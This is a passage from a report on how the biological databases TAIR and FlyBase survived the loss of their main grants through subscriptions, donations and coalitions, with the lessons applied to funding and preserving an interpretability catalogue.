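TAIR's five-year NSF grant ended in August 2009. Many users wrote to NSF in support of a renewal, but the programme officers couldn't read the letters until after the decision because of a policy against considering them. According to letters and announcements in Phoenix Bioinformatics' *Historical Record of Discussion on Transition to Subscriptions* (2013), funding stayed level for one year, then fell to 75%, 50% and 25% of that amount, and ended on August 31, 2013. The journalist Bob Grant's *Plant Data, for a Price* put the original grant at $1.6 million a year. If the first year was at that level, TAIR received $4 million over the four years, compared with $6.4 million at the full rate.

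Eva Huala, TAIR's director, told users that NSF had no way to fund the running costs of a long-term data resource. Huala later described an unstated reluctance at the agency to pay for curation, which seemed too expensive and "not scalable".

NSF encouraged TAIR to consider subscriptions from the start, but the staff strongly resisted. In July 2010 they set up a corporate sponsorship programme instead, so that everyone could keep using TAIR without logging in. The first sponsors were the agricultural companies Dow AgroSciences and Syngenta, and a research organisation, the Gregor Mendel Institute. The programme ran until 2013 but did not replace the grant. In *Sustainable funding for biocuration*, Reiser, Berardini and colleagues (2016) concluded from it that voluntary payments always bring in less than compulsory ones and reward people who use a resource without contributing.

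Researchers also planned a successor, Araport, a portal that combined data from independent projects. It launched in 2014 with money from NSF and a British research council. Araport was useful, but it didn't replace TAIR's work of extracting findings from papers, and it took most of its curated gene summaries from TAIR.

By 2013 TAIR had four staff left: Huala, Tanya Berardini, Donghui Li and Robert Muller. They founded a nonprofit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, to run it. Carnegie's Department of Plant Biology, which had hosted TAIR, wished it "continued success in its subscription-based form", according to *Leading plant database goes subscription* (2013). Phoenix required companies to subscribe from October 2013 and academic users from April 2014, which gave university libraries more time to find the money.

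### How the subscriptions work

Phoenix considered charging researchers to submit data, as the repository Dryad does. That works for a repository, but TAIR's curators enter most of its data, so a submission fee would have raised little money and discouraged the few researchers who did contribute. Phoenix decided to charge for access to recent data instead.

To set prices, the staff measured how much each institution used the site. Between September 2012 and August 2013 they counted visits from 685 academic and nonprofit institutions. Size turned out to be a poor guide to use: Dartmouth, a medium-sized college, used TAIR heavily, while the much larger Florida State University used it little. Phoenix therefore based the price on use. In simplified form, the price for subscriber *i* is

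*P*ᵢ = *R* × (*u*ᵢ / *U*) × (1 − *d*ᵢ),

where *R* is the revenue TAIR needs, *u*ᵢ is the subscriber's use, *U* is everyone's use and *d*ᵢ is a discount for large subscribers. For example, if TAIR needed $1 million, an institution with 0.5% of the use would pay $5,000 before any discount. Phoenix gave countries and consortia a discount because one large contract takes less work than many small ones, and because it covers students and others who would not subscribe on their own.

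Phoenix Bioinformatics groups institutions into four price tiers. Its current rules are in *TAIR Funding* and, for individuals, in the *Individual Subscription FAQ*.

| Who pays | How Phoenix sets the price | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| A country | Share of total use, with a discount | All its academic researchers |
| A consortium | Members' use, with a 10% discount | Staff and students of every member |
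| An institution | One of four tiers, from under 1,000 to at least 10,000 paid page views a year | Its staff and students |
| An individual | $500 for 300 units, or $200 on a first purchase | One person, for a year |
| A company | One of four tiers, by annual revenue | The whole company |

In 2025, Phoenix replaced individuals' unlimited monthly and annual subscriptions with units, so that they too would pay in proportion to their use. Opening a gene page costs one unit, or $1.67 at the full price, and reopening it within 24 hours is free. A file of recent data costs 25 units.

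Anyone who links their account to an ORCID, a standard identifier for researchers, gets 50 free units a year, enough for about one gene page a week. Teachers can request free access for a course. Phoenix also gives free access to historically Black and tribal colleges in the United States and to institutions in lower-income countries covered by the Research4Life programme.

Curators add new data every week, and subscribers can see them immediately. After a year, Phoenix puts the data in a free quarterly release that anyone can download and reuse with attribution. It also deposits copies in Zenodo, a general research repository. Phoenix sends Gene Ontology annotations to the Gene Ontology's own database every quarter, without the one-year delay, so other databases can use them.

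Few institutions' subscription prices are public, but the Czech government publishes its contracts. In Phoenix Bioinformatics' *TAIR Subscription Agreement For Non-Profit, Governmental, and Educational Entities* (2016), the Institute of Experimental Botany in Prague agreed to pay $595 for its first 14 months. A later amendment lists $1,875 for a three-year term, or $625 a year. Under the *Fourth Amendment to the TAIR Subscription Agreement* (2026), the institute is paying $21,900 for three years, or $7,300 a year.

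The original contract set increases of 3% a year on automatic renewals, which would have raised the price from $595 to only about $800 after ten years. The institute may have moved up several tiers because its researchers used TAIR more, or Phoenix may have raised its prices. The amendment doesn't specify the tier, so this contract alone doesn't show the reason. The University of California's latest renewal, Phoenix Bioinformatics' *Fifth Amendment to the TAIR Subscription Agreement* (2026), covers eight campuses until March 2029 with increases of 3% a year, but the university redacted the prices.

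### Revenue, subscribers and use

Within a year of the first subscriptions, TAIR's annual subscription revenue reached $860,000, close to its 1999 budget and just over half of the old $1.6 million grant. Ten years later, more institutions but fewer companies subscribed.

| Subscribers | October 2015 | August 2025 | Share of revenue, 2015 | Share of revenue, 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 2 | 1 | 27% | 25% |
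| Consortia | 4 | 10 | Not given separately | Not given separately |
| Institutions | 146 | 220 | 55% | 61% |
| Individuals | 240 | 517 | 2% | 3% |
| Companies | 10 | 5 | 16% | 10% |

The 2025 counts come from *Recent major changes to TAIR* (Reiser, Proia and colleagues, 2026). Most institutions renew their subscriptions. The renewal rate was 98% in 2015, and *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024* reports a rate of over 95%. National contracts are a bigger risk. A few of them brought in a quarter of the revenue in 2024, and only one was left by August 2025. Losing that contract could cost TAIR more than losing dozens of universities.

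In 2015, institutions that used TAIR heavily were more likely to subscribe than those that used it lightly. Of the 120 institutions in the two tiers with the heaviest use, 61 (51%) had subscribed, compared with 46 of the 456 (10%) in the lightest tier. Actual coverage was higher because some of the others had access through a national or consortium contract. Even so, an institution whose researchers open a few pages a month has little reason to pay, and most of TAIR's institutions were like this.

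Charging did not drive away many users at first. Phoenix recorded 401,471 visits over a period in autumn 2013 and 392,242 over the matching period in 2015, a fall of 2.3%, while page views rose. The number of researchers contributing annotations grew from 97 in the year before academic subscriptions began to 123 in the year after. These results are encouraging, but they come from Phoenix's own staff, and nobody knows how much use would have grown if TAIR had stayed free.

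Later figures are harder to compare. Intellispect's *Phoenix Bioinformatics Corporation*, a copy of the nonprofit's 2022 tax filing, gives TAIR an average of 59,000 visitors a month that year, about the same as the 60,000 it reported before the change, and 13 million page views for the year, or about 1.1 million a month. Phoenix Bioinformatics' *Celebrating 25 years of The Arabidopsis Information Resource* gives over 3 million page views a month for 2023. Real readership is unlikely to have nearly tripled in a year. Phoenix has since reported growing traffic from AI companies' scraping bots, which may account for some of the difference.

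### What the subscriptions pay for

Phoenix had grown from its four founders to 19 employees by 2022. That year it took in $1.94 million and spent $2.06 million, 77% of it on pay and benefits. About $1.44 million of the income came from services, which include subscriptions, and $456,000 came from grants and gifts. TAIR's own income and staff were smaller, because these totals also cover PhyloGenes, a smaller database of plant genes that Phoenix runs, and Phoenix's work helping other databases collect fees.

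Subscription money has paid for a new website as well as curation. TAIR's software dated from around 2000, and newer staff found it difficult and sometimes impossible to add features. A small team started replacing it in January 2022 and launched the new site in May 2024. TAIR did not have to convince a grant review panel to fund the work.

Subscriptions did not cover the full cost of a new reference genome, the standard map of where each *Arabidopsis* gene lies, and TAIR's staff looked for a grant but failed to get one. They provided the computers and coordinated the work, and over 100 scientists from around the world volunteered their time. The people who had prepared TAIR's earlier versions had left, so the remaining staff had to learn how from online documentation, videos and colleagues at other databases. They had planned to finish in January 2024 but submitted the result in April 2025,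 and they advise others to make a realistic schedule and then double it.

The subscriptions also pay for less curation than the grant did at its peak, as Reiser and colleagues acknowledged in 2026. Researchers publish about 4,000 papers on *Arabidopsis* every year, and the staff say curators cannot keep up. TAIR depends less on grants than it did, but universities pay for subscriptions out of budgets that depend partly on research funding. A general cut in plant science funding would therefore still affect TAIR, probably after a delay.

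### Objections

Most of the objections to charging date from 2009, when Huala asked users how TAIR should be funded. They were predictions, made more than four years before academic users had to pay, and some can now be tested.

Many users worried about unequal access. One expected that *Arabidopsis* specialists would subscribe while crop scientists, teachers and students would struggle to justify the fee. Eric Lyons, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that scientists often need the data to write their first grant application, before they have money to pay for it. Phoenix offers the free units, free teaching access and year-old data in response to these concerns. This works for someone who looks up an occasional gene, but is less helpful to a doctoral student at a small university who checks several a day, because 50 units would last a couple of weeks and the next 300 cost at least $200.

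Other databases feared losing access to TAIR's data. Michel Schneider, who led plant annotation at the protein knowledgebase UniProtKB, wrote that free access to TAIR was essential to UniProtKB's work. Phoenix Bioinformatics' *TAIR Terms of Use* restrict reuse: subscribers may copy limited excerpts for non-commercial research, but need written permission to share large parts of the recent data. Phoenix replies that it releases everything after a year, and Reiser and colleagues found in 2016 that at least four other resources were still taking in TAIR's data. A year's delay is tolerable for many purposes, but it matters more in enrichment analysis, where results can change from one year's annotations to the next. However, the Gene Ontology annotations, which are the most important data for this analysis, become public sooner.

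Ernest Retzel, another plant researcher, predicted that TAIR would have to hire people to track who had paid for what when it could have been building tools. He was largely right. Phoenix had to write licences, negotiate with librarians, and build software that recognises subscribers by their network address and counts everyone else's page views. Commercial paywalls, like those on newspaper websites, were too expensive and didn't fit its needs. Librarians disliked not knowing what next year's usage would cost, so Phoenix began selling multi-year contracts at a fixed price. Phoenix has tried to spread the cost of selling by offering the same software and advice to other databases, with help from a Sloan Foundation grant in 2015. It has not published what selling costs TAIR, so it is difficult to judge how much of each subscription reaches the curators.

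Lyons also argued that subscriptions save the public nothing, because most subscribers are universities that pay with public money. Subscriptions probably don't reduce total public spending, but they have shifted some of it from the United States to other countries. American taxpayers used to pay for nearly all of TAIR, although the United States accounted for only 21% of its use in 2014–15. China, which used it slightly more, had become one of the two largest payers.

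TAIR has now lasted on subscription fees for more than twelve years, although Retzel and Lyons both expected charging to ruin it and Retzel knew of no database that had survived that way.

### Databases that charge for less

KEGG, a Japanese database best known for its maps of how molecules interact in cells, started charging academic users for bulk downloads after a funding cut. They can still browse its pages for free, while companies pay for both. This protects casual readers better than TAIR's system does, and the people who download whole databases often have the largest budgets. In 2014 KEGG won a new grant that covered about a third of its costs, and subscriptions paid for the rest. BioCyc, a collection of databases that includes EcoCyc, also combines grants with subscriptions. It lists three grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one from NSF.

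VEuPathDB, a group of databases on parasites, fungi and disease-carrying insects, had much less time to prepare than TAIR. Its NIH funding ended in mid-September 2024, and VEuPathDB told visitors that a dozen of its databases were inaccessible. Donors including Open Philanthropy and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative paid to bring them back. VEuPathDB then surveyed its users about what to do next, and 79% of the 1,862 respondents fully or partly supported charging for access (VEuPathDB, *Survey Summary*, 2025).

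Support in a survey does not fund a database, and the staff still had to ask for money. An appeal on the website of the Society for Vector Ecology (SOVE) warned that VEuPathDB would lose the staff it needed to survive unless users made commitments before June 2025. VEuPathDB was still running in spring 2026, when Marcela Tello-Ruiz of Phoenix announced a talk about its voluntary subscriptions, which supplement grants. FlyBase has also asked its users for voluntary fees. TAIR's experience with sponsors suggests that such payments will not be enough on their own, but they keep a database open to everyone and may fill a gap between grants.

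### Could an interpretability catalogue live on subscriptions?

A catalogue breaks even when *N* institutions paying an average price *P* cover its running cost *C* and the cost of selling *S*:

*N* = (*C* + *S*) / *P*.

The model budget in the previous section gives a *C* of $175,000 to $287,000 a year for a catalogue with one engineer. The other inputs are assumptions. *S* is $40,000, which covers part of an administrator's time, legal help and access software. The lowest price, $3,200, is roughly what the average institution paid TAIR in 2015 (55% of $860,000, divided by 146).

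| Average price per year | Subscribers needed, low budget | Subscribers needed, high budget |
|---|---|---|
| $3,200 | 68 | 103 |
| $5,000 | 43 | 66 |
| $10,000 | 22 | 33 |

TAIR had more institutional subscribers than any of these numbers, but it had many more institutions to sell to. By 2015, 146 of the 685 institutions that had used it had subscribed, or 21%. At the same rate, an interpretability catalogue charging $3,200 would need about 320 institutions among its users to cover the low budget and 480 to cover the high one. There doesn't seem to be a public count of the institutions that use Neuronpedia. But interpretability is a young field, and much of the work takes place at a few companies and small nonprofits, so a catalogue probably couldn't reach 320 institutions for now.

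If 100 institutions used the catalogue and 21 of them subscribed at $3,200 each, the subscriptions would bring in $67,000, less than a third of the low budget. Charging $10,000 each would nearly cover that budget if none of the 21 left because of the price.

Companies could make up the difference. If five AI companies each paid $30,000 a year, about twice the average that companies paid TAIR in 2015, they and the 21 institutions would just cover the low budget. This is more realistic than relying on universities, because AI companies have money and several already work with Neuronpedia. But each company would provide about 14% of the income, and TAIR's corporate subscribers fell from ten to five in a decade.

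The harder problem is finding something to sell. People pay for TAIR because its curators add new findings every week, and those findings aren't available elsewhere for a year. An interpretability catalogue of an old model hardly changes, so a one-year delay would give readers little reason to subscribe. Neuronpedia's data and code are already public, so anyone could open a free copy if it put its pages behind a paywall. Reiser and colleagues warn that subscriptions are harder for databases with small communities or close substitutes, and that charging for a new database may stop its audience from growing.

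Live computation is easier to charge for, because each run of a model costs money and anyone who downloaded a copy of the site would still have to pay for GPUs. Neuronpedia already limits how many requests each user can make, so it could keep its pages free and sell higher limits, much as KEGG gives away browsing and sells bulk access. However, live computation makes up only 3% to 10% of the model budget. Charging users only what the GPUs cost would not cover the engineer's salary, and if Neuronpedia charged much more, users could rent their own GPUs.

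A catalogue would also need money while it looked for subscribers. TAIR had four years' warning, a shrinking grant and 60,000 monthly users who already depended on it, and it still took about a year of selling subscriptions to reach $860,000.

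## Surviving the sudden loss of the main grant: FlyBase

FlyBase, the fruit-fly database, lost about 90% of its funding in May 2025, when the US government cancelled Harvard University's federal grants. It had almost no warning, whereas TAIR had four years to prepare for the end of its grant. Donations and money from other grants kept FlyBase going for ten months, until federal funding returned for its American teams. Its curators at the University of Cambridge have not got theirs back and now ask fly laboratories to contribute money every year.

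### One grant for four teams

The US National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), began funding FlyBase in 1992. It last renewed the grant in April 2024, for a term ending in January 2029, according to *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. FlyBase said the grant was worth more than $2 million a year. Norbert Perrimon, the Harvard Medical School geneticist in charge of the grant, estimated that it made up about 90% of the database's funding and paid about 16 people, according to The Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations*.

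Those people worked at four universities. Harvard received the grant and passed part of it to Indiana and Cambridge as subawards. In *Featured Resource*, Trovisco (2022) describes each team's work. The staff numbers come from FlyBase's and Cambridge's appeals and from The Transmitter.

| Team | Main work | Staff who depended on the grant in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Database software; curation of gene structures, expression patterns and disease models | 8, half of them part-time |
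| Indiana | Website and search tools | 3 |
| Cambridge | Curation of genes, mutations and their effects | 5 |
| New Mexico | General curation | 1 |

This division of labour meant that no team could run FlyBase alone. Cambridge's curators could keep reading papers without Harvard, for example, but somebody still had to maintain the database that stored their entries and the website that displayed them.

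FlyBase had some other income. The UK's Medical Research Council has paid for work on gene functions since 1996, but this covers only one type of data. FlyBase had also started asking its users for voluntary annual fees to make up for the genome institute's cuts to its grant. Harvard collected the fees and reported them as extra income on the federal grant, so FlyBase lost access to them when the grant stopped.

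### Termination and layoffs

Perrimon said NIH stopped paying the grant's bills around March 2025. It formally terminated the grant in May, along with Harvard's other NIH funding. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees NIH, accused the university of failing to confront racial discrimination and antisemitic harassment on campus. The dispute did not involve FlyBase. Perrimon told The Transmitter that the database was in trouble only because its grant ran through Harvard.

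NIH's next step supports this explanation, because it showed that federal money could still reach FlyBase's staff if it did not pass through Harvard. After the Indiana team lost its subaward, NIH gave extra money to the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center, a collection of live flies at Indiana University, and this helped keep the same team employed.

Harvard paid FlyBase's staff at first. In May it set aside $250 million for researchers who had lost grants, and in July Perrimon, FlyBase's leader, applied for further support from a Faculty of Arts and Sciences programme. The faculty rejected the application on August 8. A spokesman told The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, that the programme was only for the faculty's own senior and tenure-track members (*Harvard Funding Cuts Endanger the Massive Fruit Fly Database*). Perrimon said the faculty gave no explicit reason, but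 FlyBase may have lost its bridge funding because Perrimon's main post was in the medical school.

Three days later, eight Harvard employees learned in a video call that they would lose their jobs. They made up about a third of the FlyBase team, according to The Transmitter's *Harvard University lays off fly database team*. Two had left by early September, and the last five were due to go by mid-October. The University of New Mexico also laid off its curator. Nineteen current and former leaders of the Drosophila Board, which represents fly researchers, asked Harvard's president for another year of support. A department chair replied that the university was looking for money, but did not list specific steps.

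In June, before the layoffs, Perrimon planned to freeze the database and raise enough money for two or three full-time staff, who would move its data into the Alliance of Genome Resources, a shared database for several model organisms. FlyBase was already preparing for this merger, which it aimed to complete by 2028. Freezing it would have saved most of the salaries, but Brian Calvi, who leads the Indiana team, warned in August that a static website would "quickly get stale".

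### The emergency money

FlyBase's teams had to raise money separately. The University of Cambridge's *Drosophila Genetic Database*, an appeal to European labs, warned that updates would stop after July 2025. It suggested donations of £250 from small labs and £1,000 from large ones. Labs elsewhere could donate through a new site at Indiana University.

Many researchers who wanted to help had money only in their own grants, and some funders do not allow grant money to be donated. Grants can often be used to pay an invoiced fee, so FlyBase wanted to offer invoices. In October, five months after the termination, it was still setting up an invoicing system, so some labs that wanted to contribute had no permitted way to do so.

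The American teams had raised about $75,000 by early September and $150,000 by October. That $150,000 would have lasted less than four weeks at the rate of the old grant, but it went further because the eight Harvard employees were leaving the payroll and other sources were covering the remaining teams. Most private foundations had told Perrimon they were not interested, but one donor made a large gift after reading about the layoffs in The Transmitter. FlyBase (2025) also thanked an anonymous donor and singled out a gift from the philanthropists Seemay Chou and Jed McCaleb and their foundation, The Navigation Fund. The gift amounts are not public.

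| Source of money | What it paid for | Time it bought |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard's temporary support | Harvard's FlyBase staff | About five months from May 2025 |
| Reserves held by Thom Kaufman, an Indiana professor, and NIH's extra money for the stock centre | The Indiana team | One year |
| European fly labs, the Wellcome Trust (a British medical charity) and the University of Cambridge | The Cambridge team | One to two years |
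| FlyBase's remaining funds in August 2025 | Keeping the website online | About one year |
| US fundraising, together with the money raised in Britain | All remaining staff | At least one year from October 2025 |

These periods overlap, so they can't be added together. In the first months, the most useful money came from institutions and people who already worked with FlyBase. They could act before the public appeals had raised much, and Kaufman's reserves did not depend on the Harvard grant. Public fundraising later gave FlyBase more time but did not save the Harvard jobs.

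The emergency money allowed curation to continue. In October 2025 FlyBase no longer planned to freeze the database immediately, and its staff were trying to finish the merger sooner. Perrimon expected the merger to take another two to three years, longer than the emergency money would last.

### A court ruling and a partial restoration

Harvard had sued the government in April 2025. On September 3, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts, worth more than $2.6 billion, were illegal retaliation for the university's refusal to change its governance and policies (Associated Press, *Judge reverses Trump administration's cuts of billions in research funding to Harvard*, 2025). She also found that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews (Casey and Thanawala, *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*, 2026). In her final judgment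 on October 20, she permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations (Burroughs, *President and Fellows of Harvard College*, 2025).

The ruling did not help FlyBase quickly. Agencies soon began notifying Harvard that they were reinstating its grants, and by December it had most of the money owed for past work, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Appeals Order Restoring $2.7 Billion in Funding to Harvard*. In October, though, Perrimon still had no news of the FlyBase grant. The American teams had their genome institute funding back by March 2026, about six months after the ruling and ten months after the termination. By then the Harvard layoffs had taken effect, and FlyBase had publicly thanked six long-standing team members who had left. New staff hired with the restored funding would need time to learn what those six knew.

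The American money is also not entirely safe. The government appealed in December 2025, and an appeals court heard the case on October 5, 2026. The government's lawyer argued that Harvard's claims were contract disputes, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a court for money claims against the United States. The three judges seemed sceptical, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). There was no public sign of a decision by early December. If the government wins, FlyBase could again lose its grant, which runs until 2029.

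### Why Cambridge did not get its money back

Cambridge's subaward was also at risk for a reason unrelated to Harvard, which was that it went to a foreign institution. On May 1, 2025, NIH paused such subawards because it wanted to track the money more closely. In July, NIH (2025) confirmed that it would not issue any new grant, renewal or continuation that included a foreign subaward. A continuation is the next yearly instalment of an existing grant, so the policy affected projects already under way.

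NIH has not publicly explained its decision about Cambridge, but its policy on foreign partners is the most likely reason. FlyBase blames "the abrupt termination of foreign subawards". If so, Cambridge would probably have lost its share at the next instalment even without Harvard's dispute with the government. The court ruling could restore Harvard's grant without changing NIH's rules on foreign partners.

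Under NIH's guidance, the main recipient of an affected project's funding could keep the foreign partner's share and do the work in the United States, or both sides could agree to end the project if it was not viable without the partner (NIH (2025)). Moving the work to the United States would be difficult for FlyBase. FlyBase-Cambridge records new mutations and their effects, and maintains the bibliography and the standard vocabularies that curators use, so an American team would have to hire and train people with several kinds of expertise.

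NIH has since created a type of grant for international collaborations, which accepts applications from May 25, 2026, according to Seger (2026), in *Washington Update*. Cambridge could eventually regain NIH funding this way, but it would need to submit a new application. NIH also describes the grant as one for research projects, which may not suit the continuous upkeep of a database.

### FlyBase since the restoration

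FlyBase is still maintained, although it publishes updates less often. FlyBase's *Archived Data* (2025) lists six releases a year from 2017 to 2024. There were five in 2025, including the one in December. FlyBase's *2026 Release Schedule* (2026) has only four. The March and June releases came out, but public sources do not confirm the September one. Lack of money is an obvious explanation for the slower pace, but FlyBase may also have been matching the quarterly data updates of the Alliance of Genome Resources before the merger.

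Some of the website's functions are moving too. In March, FlyBase's menu still listed its own version of BLAST, a tool that searches for genes resembling a sequence the visitor enters. The menu now marks it as unavailable and directs visitors to the Alliance's version. The latest sign of activity is a November 2026 section in *Papers with technical advances* on FlyBase's wiki. This shows that somebody is still updating the wiki, but not that curators are adding results to the gene pages.

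Curation at Cambridge depends partly on a new FlyBase appeal (last edited July 15, 2026), which replaces the separate European and American donation routes with a single annual contribution open to labs anywhere. FlyBase suggests £200, €200 or $250 for each fly researcher in a lab. Labs can now pay by card or, if they need an invoice, by purchase order, but FlyBase prefers cards because invoices cost it money to process. FlyBase warns that the database will be frozen if it doesn't receive enough contributions.

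The target looks achievable on paper. If each of the five curators costs an illustrative £60,000 a year, including the employer's costs, Cambridge needs £300,000 a year. At £200 each, that would take 1,500 researchers, or about 190 labs of eight, which is fewer than 5% of the more than 4,000 labs FlyBase serves. But they would have to pay every year, and nobody loses access by refusing, as with TAIR's sponsorship programme. The new appeal has no public total, so its success is hard to judge.

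A freeze would affect more than FlyBase's own readers. Virtual Fly Brain's *FlyBase Funding* explains that this atlas of the fly nervous system takes its records of genes, variants and fly stocks from FlyBase. Wellcome funds the atlas separately, but if Cambridge stopped curating, the atlas would no longer receive new data through FlyBase.

FlyBase's existing data are safer than its future curation, because outside copies would preserve only what curators had already entered. A volunteer downloaded a copy on February 28, 2025, before the grant's termination, and Data Rescue Project's *FlyBase* (2025) gives its size as 190 gigabytes. In December 2025, FlyBase announced that its data were also available through Amazon's programme for hosting public datasets.

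### Checks for an interpretability catalogue

The owner of an interpretability catalogue can start by estimating how many months it would last without its largest funder:

*T* = *R* / (*C* − *I*).

*R* is the money in hand that the funder can't freeze, *C* is the monthly cost, and *I* is the monthly income that would continue. Suppose a catalogue costs $20,000 a month and gets 90% of that from one funder. If that funder leaves, the catalogue is short by $18,000 a month. A reserve of $60,000 would last just over three months. Surviving for ten months, as FlyBase had to, would take $180,000.

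Few small projects have that much in reserve. Keeping the site online without updating it would cost less. In the model budget earlier in this report, servers and storage cost about $39,000 a year, so about $33,000 would pay for ten months. Nobody would be there to fix the site if it broke, but the owner would have time to look for money or a new host.

FlyBase's experience suggests several further checks, most of which cost little if the owner makes them before a crisis.

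1. **Find out who legally holds the money.** If a university or company receives it on the catalogue's behalf, a dispute involving that organisation can stop it. Ask whether the funder would let another institution take over the grant, and whether the project's leader qualifies for the host's emergency funds. Perrimon apparently did not.
2. **Keep donations and fees in a separate account.** Ask the host's finance office whether it records them as income on a grant. If it does, they are not a reserve.
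3. **List everyone who is paid through someone else's grant.** A partner in another country may face different rules, as Cambridge did. A direct grant to that partner would not depend on the main recipient, though it means another application and another set of reports.
4. **Set up a way to accept invoices, and test it with one small payment.** FlyBase was still working on this five months after it lost its grant.
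5. **Put a complete copy somewhere the host does not control.** *Making genomic data FAIR through effective Data Portals* recommends general archives or free cloud storage, and notes that this is easier for a site built from standard files than for one that needs a special database server.
6. **Make sure that people at two organisations can run the site.** Both need the passwords, control of the web address and written instructions. FlyBase had experienced staff at several universities, so losing one team did not take the whole database offline.

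Outsiders can make only some of these checks. For example, Neuronpedia's home page names several funders, which is encouraging. But the list does not show how much each one gives, so one of them could still provide most of the money.

The comparison with FlyBase is weak in several respects. An interpretability catalogue is much cheaper to run, so a rescue would take less money. The $150,000 that FlyBase's American teams raised would cover six to ten months of the model budget. However, FlyBase could appeal to thousands of labs, many of which use it every day. Far fewer labs work on interpretability, so a rescue would probably depend on one or two large donors.

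An interpretability catalogue could not count on a court to restore its funding. Harvard won its case because the US Constitution limits how the government can punish speech. A private foundation or an AI company can usually decline to renew its support for any reason, so a catalogue that relies on one should plan as if lost money will not come back.

Donations may not help if the catalogue belongs to an AI company. If OpenAI's viewers have closed, it was not for lack of a few hundred thousand dollars, and outsiders can't keep them online by raising money. For a company's catalogue, an independent copy matters more than a cash reserve.

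Computed entries go stale much more slowly than FlyBase's, so an interpretability catalogue may be able to go ten months without staff if the site stays online and somebody is ready to repair it.

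## Choosing who should maintain an interpretability catalogue

TAIR kept its curators by moving to its own nonprofit, while FlyBase nearly stopped being updated because one university held its main grant. Biology's oldest databases have mostly survived at universities and public institutes, with government money. Interpretability has no comparable public institute, so a small nonprofit is the most realistic maintainer for now. That nonprofit would need other organisations to keep copies of its data and take on some of the work.

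### Who has kept databases alive

In the winter of 2016–17, Imker found that 105 of the databases first published between 1991 and 2001 were still available. Imker checked them again in March 2018 for a 2020 study of who funded and operated them. Twelve had gone offline, stopped working properly or closed. The study covers the 67 of the remaining 93 whose maintainers had published an update at least five years after the first article. Imker took each database's funders from its latest update, and identified its operator from its website and the authors' affiliations.

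| Type of operator | Organisations | Databases they ran |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 28 | 27 |
| Government and intergovernmental bodies | 10 | 23 |
| Charities and foundations | 5 | 9 |
| Consortia | 4 | 5 |
| Companies | 2 | 2 |
| Learned societies | 1 | 1 |

There are more universities than university databases because several universities jointly ran two of the databases. No university ran more than two. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), which had 22 member countries at the time, ran eight, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics ran four each. A university probably maintains a database because one of its research groups wants it, whereas maintaining databases is part of these institutes' work.

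The counts don't show which kind of operator is safest, because Imker looked only at databases that survived. Universities ran 40% of them, which would be a poor result if universities had launched 80% of all databases and a very good one if they had launched 20%.

Imker could identify funders for 63 of the databases. All but four had some government money, 34 had only government money, and 24 had only one named funder. NIH supported 29. These figures are rough because they come from acknowledgements, which don't include amounts and sometimes omit funders. For example, KEGG's acknowledgements listed only government sources, although it had other income.

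Some of the 67 databases seemed to be no longer updated. Imker suggested that a database may survive periods without funding more easily if its data rarely need changing. If so, interpretability catalogues have an advantage, because most of their entries describe models that no longer change.

### Dependence on American money

In *Sustainability during instability*, Imker (2025) interviewed the operators of nine long-standing databases that had received US federal support, and compared the interviews with documents. The nine include VEuPathDB; the Biodiversity Heritage Library, which holds scanned and digital literature on species; and WormAtlas, which describes the anatomy of a much-studied worm. Two asked to remain anonymous.

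The University of Illinois Library's *Sustaining Critical Life Science Resources* (2025) reports that database operators expected closures to make data harder to get and reuse, disperse the people who understood it, and interrupt or prevent research. Many thought their fields would return to less coordinated science. Some of the harm had already begun, with staff putting their energy into the funding problem, support falling abruptly, and more databases competing for the same grants.

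These predictions come from people whose jobs depend on the databases, so they may overstate the damage. But the operators know who uses their data, and their concern about lost expertise fits what happened at FlyBase, where the American funding returned after the Harvard staff had lost their jobs.

The Global Biodata Coalition, a forum for organisations that fund life sciences research, has designated 52 "core" databases whose loss would seriously harm research worldwide. In June 2025, 32 of them received money from US federal agencies, according to the coalition's *Safeguarding Global Biodata Resources in a Challenging Funding Landscape*. The coalition estimated that these agencies were the primary or critical source of funding for 26, half of the core databases. The others are also exposed, because core databases take data from one another.

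At a meeting of the databases' managers, more than half of those represented reported immediate harm from the changes in US policy. Some had frozen updates or started emergency appeals. Others were considering industry partnerships, training fees or charges for commercial users. A few had decided to wait and see.

### A coalition of funders without a fund

The Global Biodata Coalition is the most developed attempt to share responsibility for databases among funders. Its membership page lists ten organisations, including NIH, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Wellcome and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. The members appoint a board, which tries to decide by consensus, and a small secretariat carries out the board's decisions.

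Membership of the Global Biodata Coalition is voluntary, and its *GBC Letter of Understanding* (2026) is not legally binding. The letter sets expected minimum contributions by funder size, from $30,000 for funders that spend less than $0.5 billion a year on life-science research to $300,000 for those that spend at least $5 billion. The money supports the coalition's own work. The coalition does not fund databases directly, according to its *GCBR Concept and Selection Process*.

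The same letter estimates that the world's funders spend at least $600 million a year on biological databases, about 0.1% of the more than $600 billion they spend on life-science research. Poveda, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *The missing link in FAIR data policy*, recommend about 1%. They also report that designation as a core database has not led to new kinds of funding or larger budgets, and that several core databases have lost major funders. Wellcome, a member of the coalition, has ended its competitive funding for such databases.

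The Global Biodata Coalition has moved slowly towards testing other ways to fund databases. Its founders held an early meeting in 2016, and it named its first core databases in 2022. In January 2025 it published nine principles for cooperative funding and raised the idea of pooling money. That August, about 30 people met in Montreal to draft pilot projects. The coalition's *Sustainability Lab* page lists three ideas: partnerships with AI companies, different charges for different groups of users, and extra services that would work across several databases.

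In March 2026 Guy Cochrane, scientific head of the Global Biodata Coalition, wrote only that it would "work towards" pilots that year (*Why securing the sustainability of biodata resources has never been more important*). The coalition's *Global Biodata Strategy 2026-2030*, published in July, still listed the launch of the pilots as a plan. It also listed as risks too little investment in the pilots and a reputation for discussion over action. The programme of the coalition's *Global Biodata Conference* in October included new approaches to funding. As of early December 2026, no results from any pilot seem to have been published, so the coalition can't yet tell a catalogue owner which model works.

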